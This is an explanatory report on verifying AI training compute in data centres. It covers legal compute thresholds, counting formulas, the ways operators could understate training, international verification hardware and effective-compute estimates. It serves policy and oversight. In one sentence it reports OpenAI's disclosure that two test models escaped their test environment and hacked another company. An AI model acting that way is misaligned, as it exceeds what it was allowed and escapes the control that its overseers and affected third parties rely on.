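# Verifying AI training in data centres: measuring compute, detecting breaches and setting penalties

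## What has to be verified, and who checks whom

Verifying AI training means finding out whether the people who run a data centre have told the truth about what its computers did. Some rules on AI depend on computing power. A law may place duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations (a compute threshold), and a treaty could forbid training above such a number. Such rules are hard to enforce, mostly because the only people who know for certain how much computing went into a model are the people who have to obey them.

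The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, defines "verification" as any means by which one party can attest to the actions of another. This could include attesting to the properties of a training run, the safety tests a developer carried out, how customers use a model, or the amount of hardware in a country. The Board adds the condition that the checking should not expose the developer's secrets. The company or state that runs the data centre is the operator, and the regulator, inspectorate, rival state or other party that does the checking is the verifier.

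### Chips, clusters, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. The first ones researchers used for modern neural networks, around 2010 to 2012, were graphics processors (GPUs). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "AI chip" only for high-end data-centre chips. Nvidia's H100 is one of these. Faster chips have since come out, but analysts still express the computing power of other hardware as a number of H100s.

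A cluster is any set of chips that works as a single system. Operators usually put the chips in one large data centre, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and distance slows the exchange. In principle, they could sit in different cities.

For these purposes, a neural network is a long list of numbers called weights, and training is the search for good values. The chips run a batch of data through the network, measure how far the output is from the desired one, shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat with the next batch. For a large model, this loop runs across thousands of chips, which must keep the updated weights consistent. Training compute is the total number of operations, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

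Inference is the use of a trained model to answer requests. The weights stay fixed, and the operator can run many copies side by side with little communication between them. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation of a training run, but a popular service gives so many answers that inference can also fill a large data centre.

The same chips can do both training and inference, so the presence of a hall full of H100s doesn't establish which of the two its operator ran. The two are also harder to separate than their definitions suggest. In reinforcement learning, a common way to improve a model after its first training, the model produces answers, a program or a person scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Producing the answers can take up much of the machine time in such a run. This work is inference done for the purpose of training,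 so an operator who declared it as inference would be partly right.

### Why check the computing

To train an AI model, a developer needs data, algorithms, compute and people who know how to combine them. Data and algorithms are information, so many people can use them at once, and nobody can count the copies. A courier could carry a training set on disks, and anyone who remembers an algorithm can take it elsewhere.

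Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are easier to govern because large-scale training takes thousands of them and a matching power supply, which is difficult to hide. Chips are also physical objects that sellers can withhold from buyers, and inspectors can count them and work out how fast they are. Very few firms can make them. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. By the Board's figures, the compute used for frontier training has also roughly doubled every six months for a decade. That is about a millionfold increase, so the training runs that regulators care about most have become large industrial projects.

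Inspecting the finished model cannot replace any of this. The Board judges that interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, does not yet have techniques adequate to reliably prove anything to an outside party.

Sastry and colleagues write that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified", and this seems right for capacity. The Board's examples of what an inspector might examine (operations per second, memory, the connections between devices) are also facts about equipment. But a rule on training restricts what people do with the equipment over weeks or months. A chip that spent March training a model looks the same in April as one that spent March answering customers' queries. Most of the technical difficulty in verifying training comes from having to find out how the chips were used.

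Sastry and colleagues also list several limits in principle. Some specialised models may be dangerous yet need little computing to train. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations. Buyers who face controls have a reason to smuggle chips or find other suppliers. Even successful controls raise a worry, because a body that can see and ration everyone's computing holds a lot of power and could leak commercial or strategic secrets. They advise leaving small-scale computing alone, and they disagreed among themselves about which controls, if any, would be desirable.

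### Three questions about one building

Suppose a building holds 10,000 H100s. It draws roughly 10 MW or more, assuming about a kilowatt per chip including servers, network and cooling. Its operator has told the verifier that the building only does inference. Inference is then the declared workload, and any training the operator does there or in another building without reporting it is undeclared training.

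When an operator says that a model it trained stayed below a legal compute threshold, the verifier needs a figure to check that claim against. The number of chips in a data centre, their speed and the time available set an upper limit on the compute that data centre could have contributed, whatever the operator says. The actual amount lies somewhere below that limit, and finding it requires records or measurements.

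A verifier has to check whether a data centre ran only what its operator declared. An operator could cheat by hiding training among customers' requests, or by training in a second data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that a rule limiting any input to AI research can be evaded by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. He includes rules that never mention compute, such as a required delay before a company may use a new model internally. If he is right, even a perfect log of 10,000 chips is of little use without some assurance that the operator does not have another 10,000 elsewhere.

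A severe penalty will not deter an operator who expects to escape detection, and a penalty that arrives after the model is finished may come too late to matter. Setting sensible penalties therefore requires an estimate of how often the checks would catch a breach and how soon.

### A regulator checking a company

A government verifying a data centre owned by one of its own companies starts from a strong position. The legislature can give it the right to demand records, question managers under oath and send in inspectors, and can protect employees who report lies. Some of these powers exist without any new AI law. According to the law firm briefing *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (Baker Botts, 2026), lawyers expect the US Federal Trade Commission's current investigation of several AI companies to compel testimony from executives and the production of documents.

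Trust is a smaller problem between a company and its regulator than between states. The company may resent the regulator, but it mainly fears that its methods will reach competitors, and an auditor with a duty of confidentiality can partly ease that fear. Governments already rely on private firms for comparable checks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives the examples of airlines, which must verify passenger lists, and banks, which must verify their customers' identities. Before renting a developer a very large number of chips, cloud companies could similarly confirm that it has notified the authorities.

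Lifland wants AI companies to report regularly how they divide their compute between, for example, AI research, safety research and serving customers, and third-party auditors to verify the reports, ideally with government support. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how such records might work. Each company would keep a database of every workload, listing the chip-hours used and details such as the chip type, user, model and data, and would publish a summary. In their example, a company that has agreed to slow down cuts research on new capabilities from 66% of its compute to 20%.

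Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version would work for that purpose. A company under a real slowdown would have strong reasons to mislabel its work, and they argue that simple logs could not withstand this. With further auditing measures, they think the error could stay at about 6% even under heavy pressure. This is their own estimate for a proposed system, so it should carry less weight than a record of audits. For the 10,000 H100s, the log would presumably show a long list of customer requests, and the auditor would have to establish that the entries are true and that none are missing.

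### States checking each other

If the same data centre is in a rival state, the verifier can enter only as that state has agreed, and no court can enforce the agreement. Each side has grounds to suspect the other's inspectors of spying. A state may also hesitate to reveal the location or size of its data centres, because those facts bear on its military and economic strength. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this the transparency-security trade-off. Rivals have little of the access and trust that, according to the Board, ordinary audits require from the start.

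Between states, technology would have to replace some of the trust that exists within a country. The equipment that reports on the chips must detect tampering, and both sides must be able to examine it for hidden back doors. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) test whether this is feasible under pessimistic technical and political assumptions. They conclude that states could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one of their schemes, states install narrow-purpose verification hardware in their data centres and set up a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where they can run computations on sensitive information without revealing it to each other. The prospects for verifying AI in mobile devices, such as weapons, are much worse.

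The Board, however, found no consensus on whether verification hardware good enough for use between states is technically feasible. The most optimistic experts thought it could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible. Harack and colleagues' conclusion depends on a large investment that no one has yet made, so it does not settle the matter, but it does give some reason to doubt that such hardware is impossible, at least for data centres.

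The means of enforcement differ even more than the access does. A regulator can fine a company or withdraw its licence, and the police and courts can enforce its orders. A state confronting a major power can stop selling it chips, leave the agreement and resume its own training, or threaten harsher measures. Each of these options has serious drawbacks for the state that uses it, and the accused government can dispute the evidence without having to accept a court's ruling.

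In practice the settings overlap. Most of the data centres that a treaty would cover belong to companies, and a company that dislikes the rules in one country can rent chips in another. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it may be good to begin with domestic regulation and expand it into an international arrangement later. One objection is that a country that restrains its own companies lets its rival take the lead. The paper responds that Chinese developers benefit from American progress, so if American companies slowed down, their Chinese rivals would have weaker models to imitate and less to steal. This effect is plausible but may not be large enough to remove the objection.

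### The letter and the accord

These questions moved from research papers into politics in 2026. In July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about the prospect that AI systems will soon automate AI research. They wrote that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped their test environment and hacked another company (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). OpenAI and Anthropic both responded approvingly to the letter.

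The signatories asked for the ability to slow down but did not ask for a pause. They also disagreed about a good deal. Danny Sawyer of Google, whose comment appears in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. Anthropic's chief executive, who had also signed, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must actually slow the rate at which they improve their models. Verification matters here because a company that fears its competitors has little reason to slow down unless it can see that they are slowing down too.

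On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of major technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. It also establishes no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

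CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. This is some progress, but the accord concerns how models behave, for instance whether they break into systems they should not touch. None of the four layers that Baker Botts lists involves counting training compute or checking what a data centre ran, so an auditor could do everything on the list without learning whether the 10,000 H100s had trained a model.

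The international effort that the letter's signatories wanted has less support in Washington. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November, shortly before talks with China's president, that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Domestic legislation may come first. The Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, but a month later Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) found the shape of any AI legislation still unclear in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Members of both parties support bills that would require frontier developers to adopt a risk framework, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the bills' scope and timing uncertain because the new majorities will face a president of the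 other party.

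## Counting the operations used to train a model

The European Union, California and New York have each written a compute threshold into law. Two honest engineers can calculate different training compute totals for the same model, because they may use different methods or disagree about which operations count as training. When a model is close to a threshold, this difference can determine whether the law applies to it.

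### The legal lines

Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and so poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against intruders. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but must supply the evidence. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which the Commission will usually treat a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

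If the 10,000 H100s in the building averaged 40% of their top speed, they would reach 10^23 FLOP in seven hours, 10^25 in a little over 29 days and 10^26 in about 293 days.

California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's briefing *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

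As signed in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act used the same threshold of 10^26 operations but covered a model above it only if the computing had also cost more than $100 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered models distilled from such a model, meaning smaller models trained with the help of the larger one or its outputs. An amendment removed both the cost test and the distillation clause and followed California's approach, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm alert, reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 and that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states' definitions are only a few lines long, so developers there have to interpret general wording on most of the questions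 below, whereas the Commission gives specific answers.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, also told the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, pointed out that the order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. At the end of 2024, no known model had reached 10^26. President Trump revoked the order a few weeks later.

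About 20 models had passed the EU's lower threshold by then. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend using a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would mean raising it regularly. But a high threshold could leave out dangerous models. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature conceded that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

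### Counting from the chips

The hardware count multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the average fraction of that peak the chips reach. Chips fall short of their peak mostly because they wait for data from memory or from one another. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

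Suppose the operator of the 10,000 H100s declares that it trained a model there for 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds. An H100 can do up to 989 trillion operations per second (989 teraFLOP/s) in the 16-bit number format common in training. At full speed, the building would do 2.56 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the upper limit for the month in that format. At 40% utilisation, the count is

10,000 × 2,592,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP.

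Utilisation is the hardest of the four quantities to establish, and here lowering it from 40% to 39% is enough to bring the total just below 10^25 operations.

"Utilisation" also has two meanings. The formula needs the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that it actually performs, but common monitoring tools report the share of time in which the chip was doing anything at all. That figure can be near 100% while the chip does less than half the arithmetic it could, so an operator who put it into the formula would more than double the count. Using the wrong peak speed can also inflate the count. Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100 at almost 2,000 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit format, but this applies to calculations in which half the weights are zero and the chip skips them, and developers seldom train that way.

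The European Commission assumes a utilisation figure in its examples. For a model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time, it assumes 50% and obtains 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 40%, the total would be 5.3 × 10^23. Both are far above 10^23, so the choice between them doesn't affect whether the model exceeds that level, but a verifier would need to be more careful about the assumption for the 10,000 H100s.

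### Counting from the model

The architecture count starts from the model and its data. Each round of the training loop has a forward pass, which produces the output, and a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights. The total is the number of passes multiplied by the operations in each. For a dense model, which uses all its weights on every piece of text, there is a simple approximation:

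C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, here meaning the weights, and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers split text. The six is the number of operations per weight for each token. The forward pass uses two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass calculates how the error depends on each layer's inputs and on the weights. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so together they add four more.

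If the operator's model has 300 billion parameters and the training data came to 5.5 trillion tokens, the count is

6 × 300 × 10^9 × 5.5 × 10^12 = 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

Training data counts each time the model processes it. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model made 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, which the Commission counts as about 10 trillion tokens.

The formula omits the operations used to compare each token with the others in the context, the stretch of text that the model handles at once. The ratio of these operations to the ones the formula counts is roughly the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside the network). A dense model with 300 billion parameters might have a width of about 16,000. With a context of 8,000 tokens, the comparisons would then add about 4%, enough to raise a count of 9.9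 × 10^24 operations to 1.03 × 10^25 and put the model over the EU's threshold. With a context of 128,000 tokens, they would add about two thirds.

In a footnote on when the approximation is safe, the Commission compares the context length with the number of parameters instead of the model's width. This looks like a mistake, because almost every language model would pass that test, however long its context. A developer who trains on long texts should still count the extra operations.

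### When the counts disagree

The hardware count puts the example model just above 10^25 operations, and the simple architecture count puts it just below. The difference is under 4%, or about one day of computing at the data centre, so it gives no reason to think anyone lied.

Developers may use either method, or another, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The European Commission also expects them to document their assumptions. A developer that reports 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore claiming that the true total is between about 6.9 × 10^24 and 1.29 × 10^25. The margin allows for estimation errors, but the legal threshold remains 10^25 FLOP. A model with a reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 could therefore be above or below the threshold.

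The Commission's notification rules help a little. Developers must estimate the total before the main training run starts, which is feasible because they have to reserve the chips in advance. If the estimate meets the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and describing how they got it. If it falls short, they must keep track of the total throughout the model's life. For the example model, the gap between 9.9 × 10^24 and 10^25 is about seven hours of the building's computing, so almost any serious fine-tuning would take it over the threshold.

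A verifier comparing the two totals should ask where the 40% utilisation figure came from. Engineers often calculate utilisation by dividing 6 × P × D by the training time and then by the peak speed, which in this case would give 38.6%. If the operator did that, the hardware count just reproduces the architecture count, so their agreement is not evidence that either is right. An independent check needs a utilisation figure from the chips' counters or from an outside measurement, such as power use.

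Erben and colleagues list agreement between the two methods as one possible way to verify a declared total. This check is probably most useful for catching large lies. If an operator declared only 3 × 10^24 FLOP for a month in which training the model used the whole building, that would imply a utilisation of about 12%, and the operator should have to explain why it was so low.

Sometimes, even after the verifier has replaced the approximations with logs, some totals will be above the threshold and others below it. It then seems best to treat the model as covered. A model's abilities don't change at exactly 10^25 operations, and a developer who thinks the duties are inappropriate can still contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do. The Commission also doesn't have to accept the developer's arithmetic, since its powers to evaluate models and restrict their access to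 the market took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Rival states would be unlikely to accept an official's discretion, so a treaty would need a firmer rule, perhaps a single agreed formula and a buffer below the threshold.

### Operations that the chip executes and the rule leaves out

A perfect meter on a chip would count every operation the chip executes, whereas the EU's rule comes closer to counting only the operations the training method needs. The two counts can differ by more than the 30% margin.

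Recomputation can add substantially to the number of operations that chips execute during training. The forward pass produces intermediate results, or activations, which the backward pass needs. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and compute them a second time. In the extreme case, the chips repeat the whole forward pass, and the work rises from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The European Commission allows developers to leave out the repeated operations. Suppose the chips' counters show that 10,000 H100s executed 1.03 × 10^25 operations with full recomputation. In the EU, the developer would need to count only about 7.7 × 10^24 of them. A court in California or New York might well include the rest, since the chips performed them to train the model.

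An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, which are more precise. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. If the operator trained in 8-bit format and still reached 40% of the peak, the building would do about 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP in the month, and a verifier who assumed 16-bit training would miss half of it. The architecture count for a given model is the same in either format, so the operator could use the extra speed to finish sooner or train on more data. California's definition, which New York follows, also includes integer operations. The AI Act refers only to floating-point operations, so it would not count large-scale training in integer arithmetic, though such training is uncommon.

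The architecture count for a sparse model should include only the parameters used for each token. In a mixture of experts, the most common kind of sparse model, the network contains many blocks of weights and sends each token through only a few of them. If the example model had 300 billion parameters but used only 30 billion for each token, the count would be 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the earlier figure. The Commission offers 6 × P × D only for some dense models, and its general method, passes times operations per pass, gives the smaller number. State law presumably leads to the same result, because the chips never perform operations for the parameters a token skips. An operator could lower the count by understating how many parameters are active. The hardware count is a good check on such a claim, since a total of 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP would mean that the building had run at 4% utilisation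 for a month.

Failed runs use chip time without adding anything to the finished model. The Commission excludes compute that contributed only what people learnt from it, such as compute for exploratory research. By the same reasoning, a developer can probably leave out a run if it abandoned the run and deleted the weights.

The rules are less clear about work lost in crashes. Developers save the weights at intervals and, after a crash, restart from the last saved copy, losing the work done since then. If the operator lost two of its 30 days this way, the surviving work would come to about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. The Commission does not address this case, but its general rule covers compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, which the lost work did not. State law refers to the original training run, so it is equally unclear whether failed attempts count.

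A verifier should be wary of claims that a run failed, because meter readings are the same whether the operator deleted the run's weights or secretly kept them. If the developer later trains a new model starting from the kept weights, the Commission requires it to add the compute that produced them to the new model's total.

### Rollouts, synthetic data and distillation

Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models or by earlier versions of the same model. Generating this text requires only forward passes, which take about two operations per parameter per token.

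Suppose that, after its main training run, the 300-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens of answers to practice problems as part of reinforcement learning. Generating these answers, known as rollouts, takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. This raises the total from 9.9 × 10^24 to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, before counting the operations used to update the model's weights in response to them.

The European Commission's rule on synthetic data (training material that a model has produced) seems to cover rollouts, though it does not name them. If the data is private, the developer must count the operations used to generate all of it, including any it discarded. For example, if it generated 100 samples and trained on the best 10, all 100 count. The developer may leave out the training of a separate reward model, which scores the answers. California expressly includes reinforcement learning in the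 total, and it would be odd to do so without including the rollouts that reinforcement learning depends on.

The hardware count works less well for reinforcement learning. The model writes one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time fetching weights from memory, so utilisation can be far below 40%. A verifier who applied the pre-training figure to every hour of reinforcement learning would overstate the total number of operations. Little public data is available to correct the estimate. When Erben and colleagues wrote, DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

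The EU does not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell such data apart from other public text. This is reasonable for text that a developer collects from the web, but it also seems to let a developer exclude the compute used to generate its own synthetic data by publishing that data. Most companies would not want to give such data to rivals, which limits the problem somewhat.

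Distillation leaves a larger gap. Suppose a company trains a large "teacher" model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses 3 × 10^24 to train a small "student" on the teacher's answers. The Commission lets the company leave the teacher's training out of the student's total, although the operations that produced the answers would seem to count if the answers stay private. The student could therefore stay under 10^25 FLOP while gaining much of the teacher's ability. New York's original clause would have covered distilled versions of frontier models, but the amendment removed it.

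Pistillo and Villalobos argue that regulators should allow for a saving of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses an existing model in this way. One argument for the exclusion is that many distilled models are small and weak, and adding the teacher's total to theirs would subject all of them to duties meant for the most advanced systems. The Commission can also designate a powerful student as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, but it would have to notice the model by some means other than its operation count.

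### Building on an existing model

The EU adds together the operations used in a model's large pre-training run and in everything the same developer does afterwards to improve it. California's definition also includes later fine-tuning. These rules address a loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos saw in Executive Order 14110. They thought a developer could train a model to just under the threshold and then improve it through heavy fine-tuning. They estimated that fine-tuning begins to improve a language model's performance significantly, by about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original training compute. They proposed that the United States count fine-tuning compute when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute.

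Under the European Commission's rule, a company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects a change on that scale to alter the model significantly. It chose a relative threshold because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute when the model is larger. For the example model, a third is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or just under ten days of computing in the building.

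A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original model's total uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations if that model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not. The building would reach the lower threshold in less than two and a half hours. If the original model has systemic risk and the modifier passes the one-third threshold, the Commission presumes that the new model has systemic risk too.

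This arrangement can leave a model without anyone to report it. Suppose a second company uses 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the example model, whose developer counted 9.9 × 10^24. The modified model has taken 1.31 × 10^25 FLOP to train, well over the threshold. But the second company used less than a third of the original amount, and the first company's total does not include changes made by others. If one company had done all the work, it would have had to notify the Commission. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the second company is responsible. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently large enough for the rule to matter.

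The threshold could instead be a fixed number of operations. Under SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, a company would have created a new covered model if it fine-tuned an existing one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. A fixed threshold is simpler to check because the modifier does not need to know how many operations were used to train the original model, but it would miss extensive changes to smaller models.

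A developer can merge two models with the same structure by averaging their weights, which takes very little time and a negligible number of operations. The Commission nevertheless requires the developer to count the compute used to train both. Two models at 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would become one at 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold, without any further training. A meter could not detect this, so the verifier would need the developer's records of which weights went into the model. If both models came from the same pre-training run, the verifier would also have to decide whether to count that run twice. Counting it once seems right, since the chips did the work only once, but the Commission has no explicit rule on this. In California and New York, a merger may well be a material modification, though it is unclear whether the total would then include the training of both models.

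## Effective compute: adjusting the count for better algorithms

Developers keep finding better training methods and better data, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 can do more than one trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023. A regulator therefore cannot judge how capable a model is from the number of operations alone, even if the count is exact. If a law fixes its threshold at a number of operations, models with the abilities that worried legislators will eventually need fewer operations than that.

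Researchers describe this change with a quantity called effective compute. It helps estimate how long a compute threshold will keep working, but it is much less useful for a verifier to check, because it depends on the result of a training run that nobody carried out.

### What the term means

To calculate effective compute, one first has to choose a reference date and a measure of performance. A model's effective compute is the number of operations that developers would have needed to reach the same performance with the algorithms of the reference date. Dividing that number by the operations the developer really used gives the efficiency gain, so

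effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain.

Suppose the operator of the 10,000 H100s trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and the methods of two years earlier would have needed 9 × 10^25 FLOP to get the same score on some test. The efficiency gain is 9, so the model's effective compute is 9 × 10^25 FLOP relative to those methods and that test, although the chips executed only 10^25 operations.

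"Algorithms" is a loose term here for the design of the network, the training procedure and, in most studies, the choice of training data. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI (a research group that tracks trends in AI), uses "software progress" instead, because much of the improvement may come from the data.

Since nobody did the larger run with the old methods, researchers have to estimate how much compute it would have needed. They can train a series of small models with the old methods, plot performance against compute, and extend the line to the new model's performance, though sometimes the line may never reach it. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that on a hard test, better algorithms appear to explain almost all of the improvement, because early models might need arbitrarily large amounts of compute to pass. On an easy test, the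 old methods need only moderately more compute, so the same new algorithms look less important.

### Why one model can have several values

*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls effective compute a relative metric. A statement such as "four times the effective compute of GPT-4" is incomplete without the measure of performance used. The multiple also depends on the scale of training and the choice of reference algorithm.

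*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how scale affects the gain from a better algorithm. The researchers trained small transformers, the design behind today's language models, and small LSTMs, the older design they replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy level of loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A developer with a large budget therefore gained more from switching to transformers than a developer with a small one. This also means that an efficiency gain measured on small models may be wrong for large ones.

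Because of this, whether there seems to be any progress can depend on the choice of reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use a mixture of experts. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but its gain over ordinary dense transformers is a constant factor of about two, so the yearly growth relative to them is zero. The example includes no new inventions after the first year, and the advantage over LSTMs grows only because the models get bigger.

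Two measures of performance can also disagree about which of two methods is better. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with the published recipes of successive years. At 10^19 FLOP, the recipe of a model called NeoX did better than the older GPT-2 recipe at predicting a held-out collection of text, but worse on a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Moving to the newer recipe therefore raised effective compute as measured by loss on the held-out text, but lowered it as measured by the tests. Patel and Han suspect noise in the test scores, and NeoX did better on the tests at smaller scales, so the result does not establish which recipe is better.

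Specialisation probably causes larger disagreements among commercial models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines the results of many tests into a single capability score for each model. The score predicts most results fairly well, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a programming test, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test involving images. A regulator would assign a model with both traits more effective compute if they used the programming test than if they used the image test.

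### How fast efficiency improves

The most cited estimate is about 3× a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using their scores at predicting text from Wikipedia and from an older collection, the Penn Treebank. They started from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's loss L to its number of parameters P and training tokens D:

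L = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became, and the other constants describe how quickly more parameters and more data reduce the rest of the loss. Ho and colleagues then replaced P and D with effective values that grow by a fixed percentage every year, and estimated the growth rates that best fit the results. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, per year.

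This estimate leaves out everything developers do after pre-training and wrongly assumes that all developers at a given date have equally good methods. The Epoch AI essay, whose author worked on the study, reports a critic's argument that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. The essay also gives a wider interval from updated data, 1.5× to 64× a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets about 6× from its capability scores. It first asks how much the score rises with compute when the recipe stays the same, using three families of Meta's Llama models. On average, the score rises by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. It then looks at the most capable models of successive dates and finds that, at constant compute, the score rises by about 0.297 a year. The yearly gain is therefore

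e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

Small changes in the first number make a large difference. The original Llama models imply about 5× a year and Llama 2 about 4×, but Llama 3.1 implies 20×. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1× to 50×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models and assumes that the gain is the same at every scale, because there was too little data to test this. The same data give about 9× if one follows the most efficient models over time instead of the most capable ones.

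The highest of these estimates measures something slightly different from the others. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an ability falls once some developer has reached it. For each of a dozen levels on an index of ten common tests, the post fits a line through the models that set new records for reaching that level with the least compute. Over models from 2023 to 2025, the median slope is 16× a year and a weighted average is nearly 60×.

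Each of these lines is based on between two and eight models, and their slopes range from about 2× to 30,000× a year. One commenter objected that a reliable method would not produce such a spread, and blamed two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability. When the MIRI post's author reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×. The median seems the better figure because a single odd model affects it less. The author forecast 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. The commenter, when asked for a prediction about one level of the index, expected a fall of about 13×, so the two disagreed less about the likely rate than about the method.

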